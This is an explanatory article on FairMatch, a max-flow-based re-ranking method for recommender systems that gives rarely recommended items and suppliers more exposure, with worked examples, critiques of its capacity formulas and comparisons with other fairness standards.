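# FairMatch: re-ranking recommendations to give rarely shown items and suppliers more exposure

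## The problem FairMatch was built to solve

FairMatch is an algorithm that revises another program's recommendation lists so that items the program rarely recommends reach more people. This is called re-ranking, and it doesn't require changing or retraining the original program, known as the base recommender. The base recommender produces a long list for each user, of 50 items for example, and FairMatch chooses from it the ten or so that the user sees. A later version also gives more exposure to rarely recommended suppliers, such as the artist of an album or the maker of a film.

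Masoud Mansoury developed FairMatch as a doctoral student at Eindhoven University of Technology, with Himan Abdollahpouri, Mykola Pechenizkiy, Bamshad Mobasher and Robin Burke. The first version, *FairMatch* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020), appeared at the UMAP conference on user modelling in July 2020. It dealt with items and left suppliers to future work. The supplier version, *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, appeared as a preprint in July 2021 (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2021) and in the journal ACM Transactions on Information Systems in April 2022 (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2022). Mansoury defended the doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2021), on 14 October 2021, with Pechenizkiy as main supervisor and Mobasher and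 Burke as co-supervisors. Its FairMatch chapter covers the same material as the journal article, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### How popular items crowd out the rest

Most recommenders work in two phases (Adomavicius and Kwon, 2011, *Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity*). They first estimate how much a user would like each item the user has not yet tried, then sort the items by that estimate and show the top few.

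One classic way to make the estimate is user-based collaborative filtering, UserKNN for short, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar histories. Mansoury gives the formula as

$$\hat r_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v}(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)\,\mathrm{Sim}(u,v)}{\sum_{v}\mathrm{Sim}(u,v)}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the average rating that user $u$ gives, $v$ runs over the similar users, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how alike two users are. Suppose Ana's average is 3.5 and two similar users have rated a certain film. One of them (similarity 0.8) put it a full point above their own average, the other (similarity 0.4) half a point below. The prediction for Ana is 3.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/1.2 = 4.0.

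This method can recommend a film to Ana only if somebody similar to her has rated it. Somebody nearly always has if the film is a blockbuster, but an obscure film may have no such rating, and then it can't appear on Ana's list however much she would have enjoyed it. Adomavicius and Kwon cite this shortage of data as one explanation for a rich-get-richer effect in recommendation. Other kinds of algorithm do not rely on neighbours, but they learn from the same lopsided ratings. In the film data that Mansoury used, 6.5% of the films hold a third of all the ratings. Tuning for accuracy also favours popular films, because a list of films that nearly everybody likes scores well, and a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to change it.

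The result is popularity bias, in which a few popular items take up most of the recommendations and the majority get little attention. Mansoury and colleagues measured it in 2021 using a version of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, that had 6,040 users and 3,079 films. They ranked the recommended films by visibility, the number of users' lists a film appears in, and divided the ranking into ten equal-sized groups. The most visible tenth reached about 80% of users under UserKNN. The figure was near 70% under Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which represents users and items by hidden factors learned from past interactions, and about 65% under Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), which uses a neural network. The figures for the second tenth were 10%, 17% and 19%, respectively.

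The paper describes these figures as percentages of users, but they are probably shares of all recommendations, because the top two groups add up to between 84% and 90% under each algorithm, leaving a plausible remainder for the other eight. If so, four fifths of the recommended films received only 10 to 16% of the recommendations.

The bias can also grow over time, because people choose from what they are shown and the system learns from their choices. Mansoury simulated this loop on MovieLens for 20 rounds. In each round, the algorithm trained on the current ratings and produced recommendation lists, simulated users picked items from the lists (more often from the top), and their picks went into the data for the next round. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms tested, most steeply under BPR, while the share of the catalogue being recommended shrank.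 The simulated users chose by rank alone, so the experiment is better evidence that the loop can amplify bias than of how fast it does so.

### Measuring the damage

Making each user's list more varied does not solve this problem. Mansoury and colleagues imagine a system that shows every user the same ten items, all unlike one another. Each list is diverse, but the system recommends only ten items in total, which would be 0.3% of the films in a catalogue the size of MovieLens. FairMatch is designed to increase aggregate diversity, or coverage, which is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's final list.

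Recommending less popular items can help users, who already know the popular ones and learn little from seeing them recommended. It may also help the business. Adomavicius and Kwon give the example of Netflix, which pays less to license little-watched films than new releases and big hits.

A small example makes the usual measures easier to understand. A catalogue has five films, A to E, and four users each get two recommendations, eight in all. System X recommends A and B to everyone. System Y also recommends A to everyone, but its second recommendation is B for the first user, C for the second, D for the third and E for the fourth.

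Precision is the share of recommended items that the user chose in the held-out test data, which researchers hide from the algorithm while it trains. Suppose the hidden choices are A and B for each of the first two users, A for the third and D for the fourth. System X then has five hits in eight recommendations, and System Y has four.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the recommendations fall. Order the $m$ items from least to most recommended, write $p_k$ for the share of all recommendations that goes to the $k$-th, and compute

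$$G=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(2k-m-1)\,p_k .$$

Zero means perfect equality. In System Y, four films each have a share of 1/8 and film A has 4/8. The weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the weighted sum of the shares is 1.5, and dividing by 4 gives 0.375.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 40% | 100% |
| Gini index, recommended films only | 0 | 0.375 |
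| Gini index, whole catalogue | 0.75 | 0.375 |

System X in the third row has a perfect Gini index even though it never shows three of the five films, because it spreads its recommendations evenly over the other two. Mansoury and colleagues warn about this problem and advise reading the Gini index together with coverage. The last row shows that the problem arises only when the calculation leaves out films the system never shows. The 2021 paper describes its Gini index as calculated over the recommended items, so the advice also applies to its results.

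Coverage can also make a system look better than it is. Antikacioglu and Ravi point out in *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* that it counts an item shown once the same as an item shown thousands of times. A system that recommends each of *n* items twice has the same coverage as one that recommends a single favourite *n* times and every other item once. When users far outnumber items, even very obscure items may appear in someone's recommendations by chance. For this reason, Mansoury and colleagues added a stricter measure in 2021 that counts only items appearing at least a chosen number of times, such as five.

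### Why helping rare items need not help rare suppliers

The people and firms that supply the neglected items have an interest in being seen. Mansoury and colleagues grouped the film-makers in MovieLens by visibility, as they had grouped the films, and found the same long tail under all three algorithms.

Promoting rarely shown items often gives less popular suppliers more exposure too, since popular suppliers tend to own the popular items, but it doesn't always. The 2021 paper gives a small example in which three algorithms each pick three items for a user. Some of the items in the pool are highly visible and some are not, and each comes from supplier A or supplier B. The first algorithm ranks by relevance alone and picks the three best matches, which all come from A. The second also uses item visibility and swaps in some rarely shown items, but those belong to A too, as when a star's hit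 album is replaced with a forgotten one by the same star. Only the third, which takes account of who supplies each item, includes anything from B.

Item visibility and supplier visibility can differ only when some suppliers have several items, because a supplier with one item is as visible as that item.

Mixing suppliers within each user's list is also not enough. Mansoury applies the example of the ten identical recommendations to suppliers: if every user gets the same ten items from ten different suppliers, each list looks fair, but every other supplier in the catalogue gets no exposure. Fixing this requires considering all the lists together.

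### Two earlier graph methods

Before FairMatch, Adomavicius and Kwon had already treated the lists as one connected problem. They did so by finding the maximum flow, which is the most that can pass from a source to a sink through a network whose links have limited capacities. In their network, a link of capacity N runs from the source to each user, where N is the length of the final list. Links of capacity 1 run from each user to every item with a high enough predicted rating for that user, and from each item to the sink. Because an item can pass only one unit to the sink, however many users it could be recommended to, the maximum flow equals the largest possible number of distinct items in the lists.

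Finding that maximum sometimes means undoing earlier choices. In the paper's example, each user gets one recommendation. Five of six users already have an item, and every item that would suit the sixth is taken. The algorithm gives the sixth user the first user's item and moves the first user to an item that nobody has yet, so six distinct items are recommended instead of five.

Places that the flow leaves empty go to the items with the highest predicted ratings. On a MovieLens sample with 1,919 films, ordinary ten-item lists from user-based filtering contained 263 different films. The flow method raised that to 1,107, while the average predicted rating fell by only 0.01, from 4.34. The rating fell so little because the flow step can place each film at most once, and the sample's 2,830 users had 28,300 places to fill. At least 93% of the places therefore still went to the films with the highest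 predicted ratings, and a film that had never been recommended might now appear on only one person's list. *Optimization-Based Approaches for Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity* (Adomavicius and Kwon, 2014), a journal version, added a greedy heuristic and an integer-programming method, also to maximize aggregate diversity.

Antikacioglu and Ravi asked for more than a single appearance. In work that they presented in 2017 as *Post Processing Recommender Systems for Diversity*, the designer sets a target for each item, the number of lists it ought to appear in, and the algorithm looks for the lists that come closest. The distance to be minimized, which they call discrepancy, is

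$$\sum_j |d_j - a_j|$$

with $a_j$ the target for item $j$ and $d_j$ the number of lists it actually gets into. In the toy catalogue a designer might share out the eight recommendations as 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 for films A to E. System X, with counts of 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, has a discrepancy of 8. System Y, with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has a discrepancy of 4. (The FairMatch papers describe the target as a maximum number of appearances, but the formula penalizes a shortfall just as much as an excess.)

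The method again computes a flow, this time through a network in which some links carry a penalty. Only appearances beyond an item's target are penalized, by 2 each, because the total number of places is fixed and every surplus appearance leaves some other item one short. A second pass then picks the solution with the highest total predicted rating from those with the lowest discrepancy. If the designer sets every target to 1, the method maximizes coverage, which was the 2011 goal.

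Someone still has to choose the targets, and it is far from obvious how often each of 3,000 films should appear. FairMatch sets no targets. It uses maximum flow to find items that rank well for particular users but appear on few lists, and moves those items up. Mansoury and colleagues present the absence of targets as freedom to promote good items wherever the method finds them. But without a target, the designer cannot say in advance how evenly the recommendations will be spread.

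## How FairMatch rebuilds the lists, step by step

FairMatch processes all users' long lists together. It turns the lists into a graph, weights the links, runs a maximum-flow computation to select candidate items, and swaps the candidates into the final lists. The supplier version differs only in how the weights measure visibility.

A small example with four films, A to D, and five users illustrates the steps. The base recommender proposes three films to each user ($t = 3$), and each user sees two of them ($n = 2$).

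| User | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | A | B | C |
| u2 | A | B | C |
| u3 | B | A | D |
| u4 | A | B | C |
| u5 | B | A | C |

Without FairMatch, everybody sees A and B, and nobody sees C or D. Coverage is two films out of four.

### Weighting the links

The graph has a node for each item on the left, a node for each user on the right, and a link wherever an item appears in a user's long list. Mansoury and colleagues give the link between item $i$ and user $u$ the weight

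$$w_{iu} = \lambda \times rank_{iu} + (1-\lambda) \times degree_i$$

Here $rank_{iu}$ is the item's position in the user's long list, where 1 is the best match, and $degree_i$ is the item's visibility, the number of long lists it appears in. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much each counts. A light link means the item suits the user, appears in few long lists, or both.

Ranks run from 1 to $t$, but visibility can reach the thousands, so FairMatch rescales visibility to the range of the ranks. The papers give no formula for this. The simplest choice is linear scaling, with the lowest visibility mapped to 1 and the highest to $t$. This turns the example's visibilities of 5, 5, 4 and 1 into 3, 3, 2.5 and 1.

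With λ = 0.5, the link between A and u1 weighs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The link between D and u3 weighs 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 2. The two films differ only in their totals, because A has five links and D has one.

| Film | Visibility | Rescaled | Ranks (u1 to u5) | Total link weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 11.5 |
| C | 4 | 2.5 | 3, 3, –, 3, 3 | 11 |
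| D | 1 | 1 | –, –, 3, –, – | 2 |

FairMatch looks for items whose links have a low total weight. The total can be low because the item has few links, because its low visibility makes each link light, or because it ranks near the top for the users who get it. Low visibility therefore lowers the total in two ways, through the number of links and the weight of each, and the first still applies when λ = 1.

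### Setting the capacities

To turn the graph into a flow network, FairMatch adds a source with a link to every item and a sink with a link from every user. Each link between an item and a user has its weight as its capacity. All the source links share one capacity and all the sink links share another, so that no item or user starts with an advantage.

The calculation starts from $C_T$, the sum of all the link weights, and divides it evenly over the items and then over the users, rounding up:

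$$\text{share per item: } c_I = \lceil C_T / |I| \rceil \qquad \text{share per user: } c_U = \lceil C_T / |U| \rceil$$

Here $|I|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of items and users in the graph. (The papers write the two shares as $C_{eq}(I)$ and $C_{eq}(U)$.) With $g$ for the greatest common divisor of the two shares, the capacities are

$$\text{source link} = \frac{\min(c_I,\, c_U)}{g}, \qquad \text{sink link} = \frac{c_I}{g}$$

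In the example, $C_T$ is 35.5. The share per film is 8.875, rounded up to 9, and the share per user is 7.1, rounded up to 8. Since 9 and 8 have no common divisor above 1, each source link has a capacity of 8 and each sink link a capacity of 9.

### Finding the candidates

FairMatch computes the maximum flow with the push-relabel algorithm. In the lecture notes *Push-Relabel Algorithms*, Zeh (2025) compares the flow to water running downhill. Each node's label acts as its height, and flow can move only from a higher node to a lower one. In FairMatch, the source starts at height $|I| + |U| + 2$, the number of nodes in the network. Items start at 2, users at 1 and the sink at 0.

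The algorithm first sends each item as much flow as its link from the source can hold. It then pushes the flow from items to users and from users to the sink. If a node has flow left over and no neighbour with a lower label has room for it, the algorithm raises the node's label until the flow can leave. An item whose links to users are all full can only send its surplus back to the source, which requires a label higher than the source's. In an example from Mansoury and colleagues, a node holds 15 units and has two outgoing links with room for 8 and 4. The remaining three units have to go back, and the node's label ends up one higher than the source's.

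When the flow has settled, FairMatch selects every item whose label is at least as high as the source's starting label. In the example, each film receives 8 units. A, B and C pass on all 8, because their links can carry 11 or more. D can pass on only 2, so it returns 6 and its label rises to 12, above the source's 11. The sink links never fill up, because they can carry 9 units and no user can receive more than 7.25, so D is the only candidate.

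FairMatch records D and its link to u3, removes D from the graph, recalculates the weights and runs push-relabel again. It stops at the first round that selects nothing. In the example, this happens in the second round, where the source capacity is 7 and each of the three remaining films can pass on at least 8.

As long as no sink link fills up, the flow computation reduces to selecting an item as a candidate if its total link weight is less than the source capacity. If users outnumber items and $g$ is 1, the source capacity is the average total weight of a user's long list, which is $t$ times the average link weight. An item with links of average weight therefore becomes a candidate if it appears in fewer than about $t$ long lists.

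Relevance has less influence on which items FairMatch selects than the papers' phrase "high-quality items" suggests. With $t$ = 50 and λ = 0.5, the ranks alone contribute 637.5 to the source capacity, and visibility adds at least 25. A film that ranks 50th in 20 users' long lists has a total of about 515 if the most popular films appear in thousands of lists. FairMatch still selects it, even though it's the worst match on every list it appears in. D is similar, since it comes last in the only list that contains it. FairMatch limits the damage mainly by recommending a candidate only to users who already have it in their long lists.

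### Rebuilding the lists

FairMatch now returns to the base recommender's top $n$ items for each user and counts how many of these short lists each item appears in. It sorts the user's short list by that count, from least to most visible, and sorts the user's candidates in the same way. With $I_C$ for the user's candidates, it removes

$$\min(\beta \times n,\; |I_C|)$$

items from the most visible end of the short list and adds the same number of candidates at the end. The setting β, above 0 and at most 1, caps the fraction of the list that can change.

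In the example, only u3 has a candidate, film D. The short list for u3 is B, A, and both films appear in all five short lists, so they tie. The papers don't say how to break ties. If A is removed because it ranks lower for u3, the new list is B, D. The other four lists stay the same, and coverage rises from two films to three.

Users still don't see C. It appears in four long lists, and FairMatch measures visibility in those lists, so C looks almost as popular as A and B. But C comes third in all four, and users see only the first two films. FairMatch can therefore fail to promote an item that the base recommender often includes in its long lists but never shows.

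FairMatch removes the most visible items regardless of rank, so the swap can also take away a user's best recommendation. A blockbuster that the base recommender ranked first may be the first item removed. The papers don't specify what happens if a candidate is already in the user's short list, and an implementation should skip such items to avoid duplicates. In 2020, Mansoury and colleagues left for future work the question of where in the list to place a candidate.

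### The settings

The method has four parameters: λ, β and the two list lengths. Mansoury and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Higher values put more weight on accuracy and less on exposure. At λ = 0 the weights don't depend on rank, so an item at the top of users' long lists has no advantage over an equally rare item at the bottom.

The experiments used β = 0.6 on music data from Last.fm, which allows six replacements in a ten-item list, and β = 1 on MovieLens, which allows the whole list to change. The main experiments used long lists of $t$ = 50 items and final lists of $n$ = 10. Increasing $t$ gives FairMatch more items to choose from and raises the source capacity, so items can appear in more lists and still qualify, but the extra items are weaker matches.

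Readers who start from the 2020 paper need to be careful with its settings. The weight formula there is

$$w_{iu} = \alpha \times degree_i + (1-\alpha) \times rank_{iu}$$

so α corresponds to 1 − λ, and a high α should favour exposure. Mansoury and colleagues say as much when they describe the set-up, but their discussion of the results says that precision increases with α and diversity decreases. The formula supports the first statement. The 2020 version also has no β and can replace the whole list.

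### Where the approach comes from

FairMatch adapts a method designed for a different problem. *Fair-by-design matching* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2020) studies how to match people to places, such as applicants to jobs, when there are too few places for everyone. Often several equally large matchings are possible, each leaving out different people, so a program that always picks the same matching always leaves out the same people. García-Soriano and Bonchi therefore choose the matching by lottery and ask which lottery would be fairest.

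Their answer is maxmin fairness. A lottery is maxmin-fair if raising anyone's chance of a place would lower the chance of somebody who is no better off. Suppose four applicants compete for three jobs. Three are qualified only for the same two jobs, and the fourth can do the remaining one. The fair lottery always places the fourth applicant and gives the others a chance of 2/3 each. Giving all four a chance of 2/3 would look more equal, but it would sometimes leave a job empty without helping anyone.

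García-Soriano and Bonchi also use a flow network to find groups that are short of places. The link from the source to each applicant has capacity $p$, the chance being tested, and the link from each job to the sink has capacity 1. The links between applicants and jobs have unlimited capacity. If $p$ is 0.9, the three competing applicants receive 2.7 units, but their two jobs can pass on only 2. The algorithm uses this shortfall to identify the group, then separates these applicants and their jobs from the rest.

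The maxmin guarantee depends on the middle links having unlimited capacity, because flow can then be blocked only if a group of people has too few places between them. FairMatch uses its own weights as the capacities, so an item can also return flow because its links have low capacity. For example, D returned 6 units although its only user, u3, had plenty of room left. The guarantee therefore does not apply to FairMatch. FairMatch also produces one fixed set of lists, whereas the original method runs a lottery.

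The change also makes it less clear what FairMatch should remove after each round. In fair matching, a group's jobs leave the network with the group because they must go to its members. The FairMatch papers are ambiguous about the equivalent step. The introduction to the journal article says that the algorithm removes the selected items, while the method section says that it separates the items "and their connected right nodes", which are the users. Mansoury's thesis has the same ambiguity.

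Removing users can change which items FairMatch selects. If u3 is removed along with D, then A, B and C each appear in all four remaining long lists, and linear rescaling no longer works because their visibilities are equal. Setting all three visibilities to 1 gives A a total weight of 4.5, below the source capacity of 5, so FairMatch would select A, a film that everyone already sees. Keeping the users avoids this and also lets a user receive candidates from more than one round.

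### Two problems with the capacities

The published capacity formulas have two further problems, which the papers do not discuss. The calculations below apply the formulas directly and do not come from the papers.

FairMatch divides the source and sink capacities by the common divisor $g$ but leaves the weights between items and users unchanged, which makes those weights too large relative to the capacities. The same division is harmless in fair matching because the links between the source and sink sides have no capacity limit.

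The example shows this if λ is 1 instead of 0.5. The total weights become 7 for A, 8 for B, 12 for C and 3 for D, which add up to 30. The shares are then 8 per film and 6 per user, with a common divisor of 2, so the source capacity is 6/2 = 3. D's single link can carry exactly 3, so D returns nothing, FairMatch selects no candidates, and the lists don't change. Without the division, the source capacity would be 6, D would return 3 units, and FairMatch would select it.

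Whether two rounded numbers share a divisor is mostly an accident. Mansoury gives an example with a total weight of 100, five items and eight users, where the shares are 20 and 13 and the source capacity is 13. If the total were 4% lower, at 96, the shares would be 20 and 12, with a common divisor of 4, and the source capacity would drop to 3. When there are as many items as users, the two shares are identical and the source capacity is always 1. Because no link weighs less than 1, the weights then have no effect on the selection. Leaving out the division by the common divisor solves the problem.

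The other problem arises when items outnumber users. The share per item is then no larger than the share per user, so the source and sink links get the same capacity, $s$. The items receive $|I| \times s$ units in total, but the sink can take only $|U| \times s$, so at least $(|I| - |U|) \times s$ units must go back. Since no item can return more than $s$, at least $|I| - |U|$ items become candidates, regardless of their ranks and visibility.

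This affects the Last.fm data, which have 2,000 users and 6,817 albums. Not every album appears in a long list, but even the base recommenders' ten-item lists together contain 46% to 64% of the albums, or at least 3,100. Under the published formulas, FairMatch must therefore select more than 1,100 albums in the first round. MovieLens doesn't have this problem because it has more users than films.

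The selection can also become arbitrary. When a user's sink link is full, surplus flow must return through one of the items linked to that user, and more than one item may be able to take it. Zeh shows that push-relabel finds a maximum flow with any order of operations, but the order can determine which item returns the surplus. Two correct implementations could therefore promote different items from the same lists. Raising the sink capacity until no sink link fills up removes both the forced selections and the dependence on order.

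## Using FairMatch for suppliers, and the fairness it gives them

The supplier version of FairMatch changes one term in the link weights. The item version counts the long lists that an item appears in. For suppliers, Mansoury and colleagues add up that count over everything the same supplier owns:

$$w_{iu} = \lambda \times rank_{iu} + (1-\lambda) \times \sum_{j \in A(s_i)} degree_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the supplier of item $i$, and $A(s_i)$ is the set of that supplier's items. FairMatch again rescales the sum to the range of the ranks. All of a supplier's items share the same visibility term, so a famous artist's little-known album is treated as being as visible as the artist's biggest hit.

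The method doesn't use the supplier anywhere else. When FairMatch rebuilds the lists, it still removes the items that appear most often across the short lists, regardless of who supplies them. At λ = 1 the visibility term disappears, so the two versions are identical.

The two versions also behave similarly when suppliers have only one item each. Most suppliers in the test data do, which limits how much the versions can differ there. The 2,856 artists in Last.fm average 2.4 albums each, and the 1,699 film-makers in MovieLens average 1.8 films.

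The supplier version of FairMatch allows only one supplier per item, so its user must first decide who that is. Mansoury and colleagues chose the artist for albums and the film-maker for films, looking up the film-makers in a separate film database. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Burke co-wrote, notes that a song can also benefit its writers, producer and record label. If the label counts as the supplier, FairMatch would treat an unknown artist on a major label as highly visible.

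### How a well-known supplier can still gain

The four-film example shows a weakness in the supplier version. The calculation applies the formula directly and does not come from the papers. Suppose one supplier owns films A and D, a second owns B, and a third owns C. Their visibilities are 6, 5 and 4, which become 3, 2 and 1 after rescaling. With λ = 0.5, the total link weights are:

| Film | Supplier's visibility | Rescaled | Total weight, item version | Total weight, supplier version |
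|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 11.5 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The weights add up to 31, which gives a source capacity of 7. A, B and C can each pass on all 7 units, but D can pass on only 3. FairMatch therefore promotes D, even though D's supplier was already the most visible of the three.

User u3 now sees D instead of A. Both films come from the same supplier, which still has five of the ten places. The supplier of B also still has five, and the supplier of C still has none. The swap has raised film coverage without changing any supplier's exposure.

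The new weights moved in the right direction, making C lighter and D heavier. But FairMatch adds up the flow over an item's links, and D has one link while C has four. The supplier term makes D's link heavier but doesn't give D more links.

A lower λ gives the supplier more weight. At λ = 0.25, the total for C drops to 6, below the source capacity of 7, so C becomes a candidate along with D. The third supplier then gets four of the ten places, but four users see the film that ranked last in their long lists.

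The effect is similar with long lists of 50. At λ = 0.5, a link of average rank weighs 13.25 if it belongs to the least visible supplier and 37.75 if it belongs to the most visible one. An item from the least visible supplier can therefore appear in nearly three times as many long lists as one from the most visible supplier and still qualify, and at λ = 0 it can appear in 50 times as many.

### Who is owed fairness

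*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017), which predates FairMatch, distinguishes consumers, who receive recommendations, from providers, who supply the items, and treats the platform as a third party with its own interests. Fairness to consumers might mean that a job site recommends similarly paid jobs to equally qualified men and women. Fairness to providers matters on Kiva, where donors fund small loans. Because the donors are giving money away, the concern is how it is distributed among the lending partners. A rental site may need both kinds of fairness, because tenants and landlords can each face discrimination.

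FairMatch addresses fairness for providers. The title of the 2021 paper includes the phrase "multi-sided exposure bias", but the two sides are items and suppliers, which both fall under providers in Burke's scheme. FairMatch takes users into account through the accuracy of their recommendations. Mansoury and colleagues leave fairness between groups of users, such as sharing well-paid jobs evenly between men and women, to future work.

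Fairness to users and fairness to suppliers call for different remedies. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that giving one user better recommendations takes nothing from another, so making the better-served user's recommendations worse helps nobody. But a supplier can gain a place in a list only if another supplier loses it, so fairness to suppliers needs a rule for dividing the places.

FairMatch's rule is that every supplier should have an equal chance to appear, regardless of how many items it has, so an artist with a hundred albums is due no more exposure than an artist with one. Mansoury measures exposure as the share of users who receive an item, so an item recommended to two users out of 100 has an exposure of 2%.

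FairMatch aims to give suppliers an "equal chance", but a supplier with no items in any user's long list has no chance of being recommended. The rule also doesn't account for whether suppliers are similar in any relevant way. Individual fairness usually means treating similar individuals alike, but Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, finds that most measures of it for recommenders compare all individuals regardless of similarity.

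### Three other standards

Other researchers divide exposure differently, and the choice can change whether the same lists count as fair. Suppose suppliers North and South each appear in 100 users' lists, with North always in first place and South always in tenth. North's items suit 70% of the users who receive them, and South's suit 20%.

| What should be equal | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Number of appearances (FairMatch) | 100 | 100 |
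| Appearances weighted by position | 100 | 29 |
| Weighted appearances divided by relevance | 143 | 145 |
| Gain, if North values only sales and South only views | 70 | 29 |

The lists are fair by the first standard, clearly unfair by the second and almost perfectly fair by the third. They again favour North by the fourth.

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) therefore weights an appearance in position $j$ by $1/\log(1+j)$. With base-2 logarithms, the first position has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.29.

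Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six job applicants whose chances of suiting an employer range from 0.75 to 0.80. The three men score slightly higher than the three women, so a ranking by relevance puts the men first. The average relevance of the two groups differs by only 0.03, but the women get much less exposure. Singh and Joachims report a 30% gap. Their formula gives an average exposure of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45% less, so the 30% probably refers to the absolute difference of 0.32.

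FairMatch adds promoted items to the end of the list, where this weighting matters most. One promoted item in tenth place takes up 10% of the list but gets only 6.4% of the weighted exposure. Six promoted items, the most that the Last.fm experiments allowed, take up 60% of the list and get 44%. Mansoury's thesis mentions the position-based definition but deliberately does not use it. None of the measures in the FairMatch article, including precision, depends on the order of the final list. An operator could therefore move promoted items higher without changing any of the published scores, but those scores would not measure the effect on users.

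**Relevance and earlier popularity.** An equal division also ignores how many people want what a supplier offers. Singh and Joachims show the risk with their applicants. Equal exposure for men and women lowers their measure of ranking quality by less than half a percent. But if the women's chances of suiting an employer were only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would produce the same ranking, and roughly every second applicant would be unsuitable. An alternative is to make exposure proportional to relevance:

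$$\frac{\text{exposure of group 1}}{\text{relevance of group 1}} = \frac{\text{exposure of group 2}}{\text{relevance of group 2}}$$

Rampisela gives the example of a film service that recommends blockbusters more often than niche films because more people will enjoy them. Pushing niche films to a general audience would equalize exposure, but fewer users would enjoy what they were recommended.

FairMatch draws candidates only from a user's own long list, which limits this drawback and avoids a flaw that Ekstrand and colleagues find in several proportional measures. Those measures compare a supplier's total exposure with its total relevance, so a system can score well even if it shows the items to the wrong people. But FairMatch uses relevance only to decide who may see an item, so a supplier whose work suits thousands of users is due no more exposure than one whose work suits ten.

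The proportional standard is hard to apply because it requires estimates of relevance, which usually come from past behaviour that earlier recommendations have already shaped. As future work, Mansoury and colleagues propose a related standard that would judge exposure relative to a supplier's popularity in the training data. This could stop a recommender from widening the gap between famous and obscure suppliers, but it would also treat the existing gap as fair.

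**Needs.** Suppliers may not all want the same thing. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that a new brand may be eager for visibility while an established one cares more about sales. They give supplier $g$ a value $v_e$ for each time a user looks at one of its items and a value $v_b$ for each sale. The expected gain from a list is then

$$G(g) = \sum_{i} p_{i}\,(r_i\, v_b + v_e)$$

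where the sum covers the supplier's items in the list, $p_i$ is the chance that the user looks at item $i$, and $r_i$ is the chance that it suits the user. A ranking is fair if every supplier's gain is in the same proportion to the gain it expects. The last row of the table assumes that North and South expect the same gain.

Tu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, all existing ranking algorithms for provider fairness assume that suppliers have the same needs. FairMatch makes this assumption. Their alternative requires much more information, which they suggest inferring from prices, production costs or the fees a supplier would pay for promotion. Willingness to pay is a doubtful guide to need, because a rich supplier can offer more than a poor one that needs the exposure just as much.

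### Changing the standard

Mansoury and colleagues answer part of this criticism in advance. They say an operator can adapt FairMatch to a different definition of fairness by changing the weights. For example, an operator who wants to measure exposure relative to popularity could divide a supplier's visibility by its number of past ratings. Suppliers with little visibility for their popularity would then get links with lower weights.

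New weights could not control where a promoted item ends up, because FairMatch computes the weights before it builds the final lists. Controlling that would require a change to the last step. New weights also would not fix the weakness in the four-film example, because an item with very few links can qualify under almost any weights. One possible repair, which the papers do not test, is to give each supplier its own node between the source and its items, so that flow blocked at D could go through A instead.

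Burke's own work moved instead towards systems that track fairness as users arrive. The 2017 paper notes that providers are passive. For example, a minority-owned business can reach a suitable job candidate only when that candidate visits the site, which may happen rarely. Burke suggested giving providers budgets of artificial money to bid for places. Half the total would go to a protected group and half to everyone else. With a total of 1,800, ten protected providers would get 90 each, and ninety others would get 10 each.

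A later system, SCRUF-D, can pursue several fairness aims at once. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová, Burke and colleagues, 2024) draws on social choice, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. Each aim has a software agent that measures how well recent recommendations have met it. When a user arrives, the system selects one or more agents, for example by a lottery that favours aims that have been neglected and are likely to interest that user. A voting or scoring rule then combines the agents' rankings with the base recommender's.

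In the MovieLens test, the three agents used different standards. One was to place a film with a woman writer or director first or second, another was to give films not in English equal position-weighted exposure, and the third was to make films from before 1990 a quarter of all recommendations. On a second data set, of small loans, the best combination rule scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Always choosing the most neglected aim, whatever the user's interests, reduced accuracy more.

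SCRUF-D is not a direct replacement for FairMatch. The 2024 tests covered only fairness to groups of items, such as older films, with fairness between individual suppliers left to future work. Because it is flexible, SCRUF-D also takes effort to set up. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) leaves it out of its experiments because each of the four data sets would have needed its own agents and calibration.

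### The standards in use now

FairMatch's target of equal exposure for every supplier is still common. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, follow earlier work in using it as their default, but they weight exposure by position with the same logarithmic formula as above. FairMatch's way of counting exposure is therefore no longer current. Rampisela also defines exposure by both frequency and position, and treats measures based on exposure alone and measures that include relevance as two established families.

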